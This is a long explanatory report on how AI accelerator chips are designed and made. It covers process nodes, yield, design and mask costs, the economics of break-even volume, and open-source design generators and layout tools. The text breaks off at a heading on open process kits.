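# Cheaper chip design, better use of older manufacturing processes, and the pace of AI hardware

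## How chips are designed and made, and why shrinking transistors stopped being enough

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries tiny electrical switches, called transistors, and the metal wires that connect them. Artificial intelligence (AI) runs mostly on accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. For about half a century, chips improved mainly because manufacturers shrank transistors, which made them cheaper and faster and reduced their power use. Each further shrink now brings smaller improvements and costs more. Governments and companies have responded by trying to make chips cheaper and quicker to design and to get more out of older manufacturing processes.

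### From idea to product

A new accelerator starts as a plan that sets a target market and limits on performance, power, silicon area and cost. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) lists thirteen stages between that plan and volume production, and estimates that the whole process takes several years. (EDA, or electronic design automation, is the software engineers use to design and check chips.) Architects first divide the chip into blocks and simulate different widths for its arithmetic units and memory connections. Engineers then describe each block in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuit does on each clock cycle. They write only 20 to 30 percent of this code from scratch, and reuse the rest from earlier designs or license it from firms such as Arm.

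According to Wong and colleagues, verification, which means checking before manufacture that the design meets its specification, takes up to 70 percent of the total effort. Engineers simulate the RTL with millions of randomly generated inputs. For small, critical blocks, they can also prove that a property holds for every possible input, but the proof tools run out of capacity on the wide data paths that fill an accelerator. Most of the test cases are covered quickly, but the last tenth can take weeks of specially written tests. Before verification finishes, software teams load the design onto emulators, racks of reprogrammable chips that imitate it about a thousand times faster than simulation can, and start writing drivers.

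When few enough bugs remain, the team freezes the RTL and physical design begins. Synthesis software converts the code into a list of logic gates and their connections, choosing the gates from a library of ready-made cells. The library comes with the process design kit (PDK), the files a manufacturer supplies so that designers can target its process. Other programs then place millions of cells, route the wires between them, and build the network that carries the clock signal to every part of the chip at nearly the same moment. The slowest path limits the clock speed. If a signal needs 0.2 nanoseconds to get through it, the clock cannot exceed 5 GHz. The final sign-off checks confirm that the layout obeys the manufacturer's geometric rules (which can exceed a thousand pages for an advanced process), that it matches the intended circuit, and that every signal arrives on time. Synopsys' *What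 is ASIC Design?* puts the time to design a custom chip at several months to over a year. The stages overlap, and a late timing failure can send engineers back to the RTL, so dividing that figure by stage would mean little.

At tape-out, the design team sends the finished layout to the manufacturer, usually a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry produces a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer, and then takes silicon wafers through thousands of processing steps. Wong and colleagues write that processing the wafers takes three to four months, but also that the first chips arrive 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out, and the two figures do not quite agree. Customers can pay to save several weeks. Machines test every die (the single piece of silicon cut from a wafer), an assembly line packages the good ones, and engineers run chips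 hot for 72 to 168 hours to expose those that would fail early. The first version rarely goes on sale, and a corrected one adds months and needs new masks, which cost tens of millions of dollars for a full advanced set.

For Intel's 18A process, for example, almost three years passed between the early design kit and Intel's first processors. Lead customers had an early engineering version of the kit in March 2023 and the production version in July 2024, and Intel launched its own first processors on the process in January 2026. Intel spent part of that time finishing the process itself.

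### What a process node is

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a length in nanometres. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by Samuel Moore, explains that the name originally came from two roughly equal dimensions: the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the current, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. In the mid-1990s manufacturers began to shrink gates faster than wire spacing, so the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates became longer than the name implied, and Intel's 22 nm transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates. At "5 nm", gates are 48 nm apart and wires are 36 nm apart. By the old definition, which uses half the wire spacing, that is an 18 nm node, as EDACafe (2020) reported from that year's industry roadmap.

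Process names also are not comparable across companies. Martins and Kobylinska, in *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, cite density estimates for three 2 nm-class processes: 313 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) for TSMC, the largest foundry, 238 for Intel and 231 for Samsung. Density is a better measure than the name, though it also depends on which mix of circuits the analyst counts.

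The leading-edge node is the densest process in volume production at a given time, which in 2026 means the 3 nm and 2 nm classes. Any earlier process is an older node. Older nodes of 28 nm or larger are called mature nodes, so the 14 nm and 7 nm classes are older but not mature.

Older nodes also use different equipment. They are printed with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, whose most advanced machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Leading-edge nodes use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nm, for their finest layers. A factory without EUV can print finer patterns than one DUV exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times through different masks. This technique, called multipatterning, makes production slower, riskier and more expensive. TSMC brought EUV into volume production only with N7+, a later version of its 7 nm process. SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot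 buy EUV machines because of export controls. The research organisation Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per mm², about half the 224 million of TSMC's N3P.

TSMC publishes its own figures for how much a newer node improves speed and power use. A designer can take either the full speed gain or the full power saving, or some of each.

| Step at TSMC | Logic density | Speed | Power |
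|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm (N16) to 7 nm (N7) | 3× | up to 30% higher | 55% lower |
| 5 nm (N5) to 3 nm (N3E) | about 1.6× | about 20% higher | over 30% lower |
| 3 nm (N3E) to 2 nm (N2P) | about 1.2× | about 18% higher | about 36% lower |

The first row covers two generations because it skips the 10 nm node. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, multiplied together TSMC's announced gains from 28 nm to 2 nm and got a less than ninefold improvement in power efficiency. A chart that TSMC presented at a conference in December 2024 implied a larger improvement, but the company left the chart out of the final paper.

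### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law began as an observation about cost. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line that year through five points, each showing the number of components per chip at which a component was cheapest. The number was doubling every year, and Moore extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Gordon Moore (1975) attributed a factor of about 20 in the growth since 1959 to larger dies, 32 to finer lines, and roughly 100 to circuit and device "cleverness", which wasted less of the chip's surface. Cleverness was close to its limit, so Moore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years.

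New nodes traditionally kept that pace by cutting each dimension by 30 percent, which halves the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). Chen reports in *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes* that TSMC's steps have fallen short of doubling density since the move from 7 nm to 5 nm. The economic half of the law has weakened too. Jones considered a rumoured price of $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, compared with less than $20,000 for a 3 nm one. TSMC promised a density gain of about 15 percent for a whole chip, so at those prices each transistor would cost at least 30 percent more. Jones thought the rumoured price was too high for large orders. Tingbo He writes in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026) that the cost per transistor has flattened at advanced nodes and is now rising at the leading edge. Tingbo He works for Huawei, which has no access to the newest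 lithography and every reason to stress the point, but Jones's arithmetic also suggests that the cost is rising.

Dennard scaling explains why smaller transistors used to be faster without running hotter. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) showed what happens when a designer divides every dimension and the supply voltage by the same factor k. The transistor's capacitance, the charge it takes per volt, falls by k. The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by k³. The transistor also switches k times faster, so its power falls by k². Since k² as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat per square millimetre stays constant. With k = 1.4, a designer gets twice the transistors and a 40 percent faster clock for the same power.

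Dennard's rules stopped holding around 2005 because voltage could not keep falling. Even a transistor that is off leaks a little current, and the leak grows exponentially as engineers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Supply voltages stayed near 1 volt, and the insulating layer under the gate could not get any thinner. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), without Dennard's rules every added transistor adds heat, and a chip that keeps gaining transistors will eventually melt. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors by a factor of k cuts the energy per switch only by k but fits k² as many into the same area, so a chip at an unchanged clock speed gives off k times as much heat per square millimetre. Designers therefore have to leave part of the chip idle or run it slowly.

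Wires have since also become a limit. Martins and Kobylinska describe how the resistance of copper lines rises disproportionately as they get thinner, because the lining that contains the copper takes up a growing share of the width and electrons scatter off the walls. Signal delays in the wires then offset more of the speed gained from faster transistors.

### Yield and the size of a die

Not every die on a wafer works. Yield is the share that does, and a simple model ties it to size. If defects fall at random with density D, a die of area A collects D·A of them on average, and the chance that it collects none is

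Y = exp(−D·A).

In a worked example, Epoch AI assumes a 70 percent yield for the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. This implies a defect density of D = −ln(0.70)/137 ≈ 0.0026 per mm², or about one defect in every 384 mm². An 800 mm² die on the same process would have 2.1 defects on average and a yield of exp(−2.1), or about 12 percent.

Large dies therefore have low yields on an immature process, which is a problem for accelerators because they benefit from large dies. Huawei's 2025 accelerator used two logic dies of about 665 mm² each; its successor, which relies far more on SMIC, uses two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies. At the defect density in the phone-chip example, going from 665 to 400 mm² would raise the yield of each die from 18 to 35 percent. In practice, manufacturers lose fewer chips than the formula implies, because they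 disable faulty blocks and sell the rest of the chip. Nvidia almost never ships a GPU with every block enabled.

### Inside an accelerator

An accelerator is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. A lithography machine can expose at most 26 × 33 mm at once, which limits a die to about 858 mm², so newer products join several logic dies. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit around the logic, each with up to 16 memory dies in the latest generation. The logic and memory sit on an interposer, which provides thousands of short connections between them. The interposer is usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring and no transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

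Memory often limits the speed of such a chip. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, while its memory delivers 8 trillion bytes a second, so the chip can perform about 1,700 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. A four-bit weight fills half a byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so each byte read requires only four operations. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators therefore serve many users at once, so that the chip can use each reading of the weights for all of them, but it must also read separate data for each conversation.

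Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call this phase inherently memory-bound, unlike the first reading of a prompt, when the chip processes all the tokens at once and arithmetic is often the limit. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has grown for years. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

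Energy follows the same pattern, because sending a signal means charging the whole length of a wire. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, a stack of the newest HBM moves 1,638 gigabytes a second using 40 watts, or about 24 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per byte. An ordinary memory module on the circuit board needs about 235 picojoules per byte. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, so even if it drew a full kilowatt, each operation would use half a picojoule. Fetching a byte from HBM therefore takes roughly as much energy as 50 operations, but serving the single user described above involves only four operations per byte. Tingbo He puts data movement at more than 80 percent of the energy used in a large AI cluster, in a paper that argues for Huawei's own remedies.

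The problem grows with die size because memory connections leave a logic die along its edges. Doubling a die's width and height gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge length for connections. Denser transistors worsen the problem further by fitting more arithmetic into the same area without lengthening the edges.

Shrinking transistors further is therefore expensive, adds less density than it used to, and does little to improve how data moves. There are two other ways to get more computing. One is to make design cheaper, so that more organisations can afford a chip made for their own workload. The other is to get more from older manufacturing processes, mainly by stacking circuits on top of one another, which can provide high density and short paths to memory even with larger transistors.

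## What a new chip costs to design

Design cost is everything a company pays once to create a chip, including engineers, EDA tools, licensed blocks, software and masks. Companies rarely publish it, and most available figures come from one consulting firm, International Business Strategies (IBS). IBS put the cost at about $51 million at 28 nm, $298 million at 7 nm, $542 million at 5 nm and $725 million at 2 nm. These figures probably overstate what most projects cost, in some cases by several times. Even so, design cost keeps many organisations from using the leading-edge node.

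### The IBS estimates

The first three of the four figures come from a 2018 chart, and the fourth comes from a different series. VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022) describes a later series that executives at the chip company Marvell showed to analysts: $42.8 million at 28 nm, $249 million at 7 nm, $449 million at 5 nm, $581 million at 3 nm and $724 million at 2 nm. The last number nearly matches the IBS figure, so this series is probably a newer edition of the same estimates. In the newer series, design cost rises 61 percent from 5 nm to 2 nm. Comparing the 2018 figure for 5 nm with the newer one for 2 nm gives an increase of only 34 percent.

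IBS has also lowered its estimates as nodes aged. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?*, between 2014 and 2018 it cut its estimate for the 16 and 14 nm class from about $310 million to $106 million, and for 28 nm from about $85 million to $51 million. Either the early estimates were too high or design became much cheaper once engineers knew the process. A similar cut to the 2018 estimates would give about $280 million at 5 nm and $160 million at 7 nm.

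Software is the largest item in the 2 nm estimate. Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* gives about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, which leaves roughly $257 million for everything else, from architecture to masks. IBS assumed a fairly large chip from a company that owns no earlier designs, develops everything itself and uses no AI design tools. Hardly any company works that way, since design teams reuse or license most of their blocks. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* suggests that the estimate may cover a whole platform rather than one chip, and notes that Apple based nine processors on TSMC's 3 nm processes. Divided among nine chips, $725 million would be about $80 million each.

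Semiconductor Engineering argues more broadly that no chip has ever cost what the published charts show, because no team starts from scratch. Isadore Katz of Siemens, which sells EDA software, told the magazine that a company adapts one architecture to a new process and then develops a family of parts from it. Arm said that its pre-integrated blocks saved one customer 80 engineering years on a single server chip. The first companies to use a node also pay to develop methods that later companies get from their tool vendors. The article concedes, however, that the IBS figures are the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs.

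### What companies have spent

Several start-ups have made advanced chips for far less. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) reports that start-ups the firm had worked with spent $50 million to $75 million on 7 nm chips, including software and tape-out. That is a sixth to a quarter of the IBS figure. Innovium, which made chips for network switches, raised $402 million and still had $145 million when Marvell bought it in 2021. It had therefore spent about $257 million over seven years on three generations of chips, the last at 7 nm, and all its other expenses.

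The lowest recent figure comes from Taalas, a start-up that builds a single AI model into the circuits of a chip. Its founder, Bajic, says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that 24 people made the first product for $30 million. Heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls this very little for a chip with 53 billion transistors on TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process. But the chip runs only one small language model (with some room for fine-tuning) and needs no HBM or advanced packaging, so Taalas avoided much of the work that goes into a general-purpose accelerator.

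AI chips are relatively cheap to design for their size because engineers design and check one block, then copy it many times. Repetition doesn't make the masks cheaper in the same way, because a mask set has to cover the whole chip. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) put a set at $2.25 million for 28 nm and $5.7 million for 16 nm. In its model, masks made up as much as 90 percent of the design cost of Bitcoin and Litecoin mining chips, which consist almost entirely of repeated blocks. SemiAnalysis put a set at over $10 million for 7 nm and about $40 million for 3 nm. For the 7 nm start-ups, masks therefore took at least 13 to 20 percent of the budget.

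Other estimates are higher than IBS's. Tingbo He of Huawei wrote in May 2026 that design budgets at 2 nm exceed $1 billion per chip, and blamed mask costs, complicated design rules and the depreciation of EUV machines. Foundries recover depreciation mainly through wafer prices, so most of it should count as a manufacturing cost. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Blackwell took $10 billion of research and development, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000*. That sum also paid for new technology that Nvidia can reuse. Designing an advanced AI chip therefore plausibly costs anywhere from tens of millions of dollars, for a narrow product with little software, to billions, for a platform like Nvidia's.

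### Cost per chip and the break-even volume

A company has to recover the design cost from the chips it sells. The usual formula, which *Mozart* (2025) applies to systems made of chiplets, is

cost per chip = N/V + m,

where N is the design cost, V is the number of chips and m is the manufacturing cost per good chip. For a bare die, m is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working dies on it.

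Take a large die of 800 mm², of which about 64 fit on a 300 mm wafer. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer on the 5 nm-class process used for Blackwell costs $17,000 and that about 60 percent of such dies work, so each good die costs about $440. Two of them would cost $880, which agrees with Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, where logic makes up less than 15 percent of the total. For 28 nm, Khazraee and colleagues give a wafer price of $7,600. If 80 percent of the dies work on this older process, each good one costs about $150. With the IBS design costs of 2018, and without memory or packaging, the formula gives:

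| Chips made | 28 nm: design + manufacturing | 5 nm: design + manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5,100 + $150 = $5,250 | $54,200 + $440 = $54,640 |
| 100,000 | $510 + $150 = $660 | $5,420 + $440 = $5,860 |
| 1,000,000 | $51 + $150 = $201 | $542 + $440 = $982 |

At 10,000 units, design accounts for almost all of the cost at both 28 nm and 5 nm. At a million units, manufacturing accounts for more than half of the cost at 28 nm and nearly half at 5 nm.

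The two chips in each row are the same size, but the 5 nm one does far more work. Suppose that it replaces k of the older chips. A company that needs the work of V new chips can pay N_new + V·m_new, or it can stay on the older node and pay N_old + V·k·m_old. The two totals are equal when

V = (N_new − N_old) / (k·m_old − m_new).

A Blackwell die holds 104 billion transistors, or about 130 million per mm². If a 28 nm die holds a tenth as many, and the work a die does is proportional to its transistor count, k is 10. The newer node then saves $1,500 − $440 = $1,060 per chip, which covers the extra $491 million of design cost after about 460,000 chips.

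That result depends heavily on its inputs. A team that spends a fifth of the IBS amounts at both nodes, as some start-ups roughly did at 7 nm, would break even at about 93,000 chips. The price of $7,600 for a 28 nm wafer is from 2017, and if today's price is half that, the break-even volume rises to 1.6 million. The calculation also leaves out the extra electricity, packages and circuit boards needed to use ten old chips in place of one new one. Including them would favour the newer node.

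The same trade-off appears when a company chooses between ways of building one product. Zhang and Shen (2026), in *NoP Generator*, used software to search for the cheapest way to build a package equivalent to Nvidia's GA100, the die inside its A100 accelerator. The cheapest version found for a run of 10,000 units cost $51 million to design and $1,800 per package to make. For 100 million units, the cheapest version found cost $174 million to design and $1,707 per package to make. The second version saves $93 per package, so it is cheaper overall above roughly 1.3 million units.

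Khazraee and colleagues applied this reasoning to data-centre chips for Bitcoin and Litecoin mining, video transcoding and deep learning. They concluded that 16 nm, then an advanced node, was the best choice for only a limited set of workloads, and that nodes as old as 65 nm would make specialised chips worthwhile for more workloads. Masks and licensed blocks are much cheaper on older nodes, while labour and tool costs change only moderately. Energy per operation had improved slowly since 90 nm, so a company that chose an older node gave up less efficiency than one would expect from the node names.

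### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Cheaper silicon can repay the design cost of a newer node only if a chip that does the same work costs less to make there. If the cost per transistor stays flat, the denominator in the break-even formula is zero, and no production volume is large enough to recover the design cost. A company might still move to the newer node for higher speed or lower power use.

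Zvi Or-Bach, head of the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm. Two years later, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* backed the claim with an IBS table of rising gate costs and a Samsung executive's statement that 28 nm would have the lowest cost per transistor of any node. Greg Yeric of ARM Research pointed out in a conference keynote, reported by Cadence, that all the graphs of rising cost came from a single IBS report, which relied on a model because foundries disclose so little. Intel maintained that its own costs were still falling.

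Better evidence came in 2023 from Milind Shah of Google, a large buyer of chips. According to Or-Bach, Shah told engineers at an industry conference that cost per transistor, which had customarily fallen 30 percent with each generation, had been flat since 28 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the same data as showing an increase. A year earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that cost per transistor was still falling at 5 nm and even 3 nm for customers who buy enough wafers.

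The worked example above seems to support SemiAnalysis, since it implies a cost of about $14 per billion transistors at 28 nm and $4 at 5 nm. For the two costs to be equal, a 28 nm wafer would have to cost around $2,300. That price may be plausible today, because the factories have had more than a decade to pay off their equipment. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing nodes at different ages, since a new node can be cheaper per transistor than 28 nm was when it was new but not cheaper than 28 nm is now.

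For the newest nodes, much depends on wafer prices, which TSMC does not publish. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* reported IBS estimates of about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $30,000 for a 2 nm one. TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) gives the same 2 nm price but puts 3 nm at $25,000 to $27,000, an increase of only 10 to 20 percent. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives the same percentage increase but cites a 3 nm price of around $20,000, which would put 2 nm at $22,000 to $24,000. Design & Reuse's *Rapidus to match TSMC on 2-nanometer chip pricing, Japan firm's president says* (July 2026) gives an expected price of ¥3 million to ¥3.5 million for TSMC's 2 nm wafers, or about $19,000 to $23,000 at 155 yen to the dollar.

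Jones estimated that the cost per transistor would rise 30 percent at 2 nm, assuming a 50 percent rise in the wafer price. If the wafer price rises by only 10 to 20 percent, the density gain roughly cancels the increase, and the cost per transistor rises or falls by no more than about 4 percent. The more recent reports therefore suggest a flat cost per transistor.

In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) projects that the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI die will rise from about $5.4 at TSMC's 5 nm node to around $11 at A16, its coming 1.6 nm-class process. The A16 estimate ranges from the high single digits to the low teens, and Bajarin is more confident that the cost will rise than about how much. One reason for the rise is that factories are getting more expensive. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs an estimated $28 billion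 to $30 billion at 2 nm and A16, partly because the new transistors make much of the old equipment useless.

### Who is held back

High design costs hardly affect the largest sellers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, some of them at around $40,000. A $725 million design spread over that many units adds about $120 to each, or 0.3 percent of a $40,000 price. Even the $10 billion that Huang quoted for Blackwell would add only about $1,700. For a company that sells 10,000 units, the $725 million design would add $72,500 to each, which is more than Nvidia charges for the whole product.

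Design cost does not keep large cloud companies out either. A Blackwell accelerator costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. A buyer that could make an equally good chip at Nvidia's manufacturing cost would save $23,600 to $33,600 on each, and would recover a design cost of $725 million after 22,000 to 31,000 chips. The largest buyers need many times that number. Matching Nvidia's software and securing enough memory may be harder for them than paying for the design. Demand for the newest node is also strong. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* that customers have taped out four times as many designs at 2 nm as they had at the same stage of 3 nm.

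Sellers of cheap chips and owners of small workloads are in a much weaker position. The research firm Semico calculated that a 20 nm chip selling for $20 had to ship 9.2 million units to break even, according to CDRinfo's *28nm SoC Development Costs Doubled From The 40nm Node*. For data-centre workloads, Khazraee and colleagues propose that a special chip at least breaks even if it halves the cost of running a workload and its design costs no more than half of what the owner would otherwise spend on that workload. A $50 million design therefore needs a workload that would otherwise cost at least $100 million over the life of the chip. They found that most special chips in the research literature easily met the first condition, which made design cost the main obstacle. But they were comparing those chips with general-purpose hardware such as Intel's server processors. An AI chip today has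 to beat GPUs already built for the same arithmetic, so its designers have less room to give up efficiency for a cheaper design.

Entrants also face the risk that the chip will not work. SemiAnalysis counted six revisions of Intel's Ice Lake server processor, which first ran in December 2018 and went on sale in April 2021. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had gone through twelve revisions by mid-2022 and was still not ready. Intel could afford the new masks, but the delays hurt its sales. A start-up with money for one tape-out may not survive a single serious bug. Investors who expect half of such projects to fail need each success to cover the cost of two designs.

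## Design generators, open-source tools and shared manufacturing runs

A small company can lower its design cost by reusing more of its engineers' work, using free design software, and sharing a mask set with other companies. Universities and chip companies developed most of these methods before AI agents could do useful design work, and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for much of the research. The methods have made small chips on mature nodes far cheaper, but have done much less to lower the cost of data-centre accelerators.

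### Programs that generate circuits

Engineers usually write RTL in languages such as Verilog, which offer only limited ways to describe variants of a circuit. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed Chisel, a library for the programming language Scala. An engineer writes a Scala program that assembles a circuit from registers, adders and wires, then outputs it as Verilog for the usual tools. The engineer still decides what happens on each clock cycle, but can use loops, functions and parameters to write one program, called a generator, that describes a whole family of circuits.

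The tutorial *Chisel Demo* uses a digital filter, which multiplies the latest samples of a signal by fixed coefficients and adds up the results. The designer writes the filter once and leaves the list of coefficients open. Two short lines then produce two different circuits:

```
new FirFilter(8, Seq(1.U, 1.U, 1.U))
new FirFilter(8, Seq(1.U, 2.U, 3.U, 2.U, 1.U))
```

The first is a three-coefficient filter for 8-bit samples, and the second has five coefficients. The program calculates how many registers, multiplications and additions each one needs.

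DARPA tested this approach at scale in a program called CRAFT (Circuit Realization at Faster Timescales). According to DARPA's *CRAFT Program Aims for Affordable Designer Circuits* (2015), a custom chip could cost a military project up to $100 million and take more than two years. The agency put about $30 million into CRAFT, which aimed to make the design cycle ten times shorter on 16 and 14 nm processes. In IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Plans a Major Remake of U.S. Electronics*, Bill Chappell, who ran DARPA's electronics research, said the aim was for two or three graduate students to be able to design a system-on-chip (a chip that combines processors, memory and other blocks) of the kind that often occupies 100 engineers or more. Chappell also said a team using Chisel could move a design to a new manufacturing process with about 20 percent of the original effort.

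The Berkeley team's own figures match that last claim. Alon (2018) reported in *Agile Hardware Design with a Generator-Based Methodology* that the team moved a signal-processing chip of 10.3 million gates from TSMC's 16 nm process to GlobalFoundries' 14 nm process with a fifth of the effort. Porting takes less effort because the team keeps everything specific to one process out of the main description. One program adapts the generated circuit to each process, and another stores the expert's floorplan as code.

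Generators saved less effort on the first version of a chip. Alon estimated that the signal-processing chip took 40 to 50% of the effort an estimating tool predicted for a 28 nm design, counting the time spent developing the method. The next chip had 24.6 million gates and a core frequency about three times higher, but took about half the engineering effort of the first because the team already had most of the generators. That is roughly a fifth of the first chip's effort per gate, though many of the gates are in repeated processor cores.

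Generated designs still need verification, which Alon says costs as much as design or more. Each change of parameters produces a new circuit, so the team also wrote programs that generate the tests. When a design was fully generated, the team could change its parameters and have a new, verified chip design in about a week.

Nvidia's CRAFT team described its circuits in C++. A high-level synthesis tool then scheduled the operations for each clock cycle, which engineers using Chisel must do themselves. Khailany (2019), in *High-Productivity IC Design for Machine Learning Accelerators*, reports the effort for three AI test chips. The first took 20 engineer-months of RTL and verification work. The second, which moved the first from 16 to 14 nm, took 5 engineer-months, plus help from Cadence's design services. The third, a new design, took another 20, and a team of 5 to 10 researchers went from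 specification to tape-out in six months. Joining 36 of these dies in one package gave 128 trillion eight-bit operations a second.

Khailany estimates a roughly tenfold saving in RTL and verification effort compared with writing the RTL by hand. Calendar time fell less, to six months, a quarter of DARPA's two-year baseline. Another CRAFT team, of students at several universities, needed nine months for Celerity, a 16 nm chip with 511 processor cores. All of these were research chips, which need less testing and software than a product.

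Generated circuits may be larger than hand-tuned ones. Chappell was willing to give up 10 percent of the area to let a small team do more, but did not present that figure as a measurement. *A Hardware Co-design Workflow for Scientific Instruments at the Edge* (2021) cites several studies in which Chisel circuits mostly ran at the same clock frequency as hand-written ones. How much an extra 10 percent of area matters depends on the number of chips made. On the 5 nm-class process from the earlier cost example, making a 400 mm² die 10 percent larger raises the cost of each good die by about $21. That adds about $210,000 to a run of 10,000 chips, which is small compared with the engineers' pay, but about $21 million to a run of a million.

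### Free layout tools

DARPA's next design programme, IDEA (Intelligent Design of Electronic Assets), dealt with layout. It began in 2018 as part of the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, a $1.5 billion effort to keep US electronics improving as scaling slowed. DARPA's *Research Teams Selected to Lower Barriers to Modern System-on-Chip Design Announced* (2018) describes software that would turn a design into files ready for manufacture within 24 hours, without human intervention. *The OpenROAD Project* adds that the results should eventually match those of existing methods in power, performance and area.

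OpenROAD, led by the University of California, San Diego, became IDEA's best-known product. It does the physical design, starting from a list of gates that usually comes from the open synthesis program Yosys. UC San Diego's *Open-source Semiconductor Chip Design Tool Celebrates Success* reports $17.2 million in DARPA funding and tape-outs on processes from 180 to 12 nm. A licence for a commercial tool can cost up to $1 million a year per copy, but a team can run many copies of OpenROAD at once without paying for licences, and so replace some of an expert's judgement with trial and error. Kahng (2026), in *Intro, Logistics, and OpenROAD*, describes an automatic search over the tool's settings for a small processor that, after 370 trials, had cut the clock period by 23 percent and the power by 45 percent from the default settings.

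Few published studies compare open-source tools with commercial ones, partly because commercial licences forbid benchmarking, as Kahng notes. Freitas, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP*, ran the same RTL for two blocks of a particle-detector chip through both kinds of tool. *ForgeEDA* (2025) compares only synthesis, on 20 designs, four of which Yosys could not read. Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from Basilisk*, compared synthesis results for a much larger chip after improving the open-source tools.

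| Design | Area with open tools | Power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control circuit, 130 nm (Freitas and colleagues) | 53% larger | 118% higher | both ran at 50 MHz |
| Noise filter, 130 nm (Freitas and colleagues) | 113% larger | 233% higher | both ran at 50 MHz |
| 16 designs, synthesis only (*ForgeEDA*) | 77% larger | not given | 20% longer delay |
| Basilisk, synthesis only (Sauter and colleagues) | within 50% | not given | longest path within 50% |

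Much of the gap comes from synthesis. For example, when a design picked one item out of an array, Yosys used to build a circuit that could shift the array by any number of bits, including many shifts the design would never use. Sauter and colleagues added a step that replaces this circuit with a simple selector, which cut the logic area by 22 percent and nearly halved the synthesis time. Together with better optimisation scripts and faster arithmetic circuits, this raised the estimated clock speed from 33 to 77 MHz. Open-source tools are stronger at placement. Kahng reports that on a 12 nm AI accelerator with 760 large blocks, OpenROAD's block placer gave lower power and smaller timing errors than a commercial one.

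Basilisk is also the best test of the 24-hour goal. The 34 mm² chip, made on a 130 nm process, can run Linux. In November 2026 it was still the largest chip made entirely with open designs and tools, according to *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026). In *Basilisk* (2025), Sauter, Benz and colleagues report that synthesis took about two hours and placement and routing took 24 hours on an old server processor. The finished chip ran at 62 MHz at its normal voltage. But those 26 hours cover only a single run, which came after engineers had rearranged the memories, redesigned the power grid and adjusted the placement settings by hand. A simple microcontroller that reused their setup took about an hour.

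According to San Diego's account, the project met its goal, which seems fair for small designs on supported processes. For large designs, people still have to prepare the run, and the results are not yet as good as those from commercial tools. When a language model ran the layout tools in *OpenLayout* (2026), the largest designs still broke some manufacturing rules and missed some timing targets. Nvidia's CRAFT team did get from a design change to a finished layout in 24 hours (IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine, 2020), but it used a commercial synthesis tool and divided the chip into pieces of about 200,000 gates.

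### Open process kits and shared wafers

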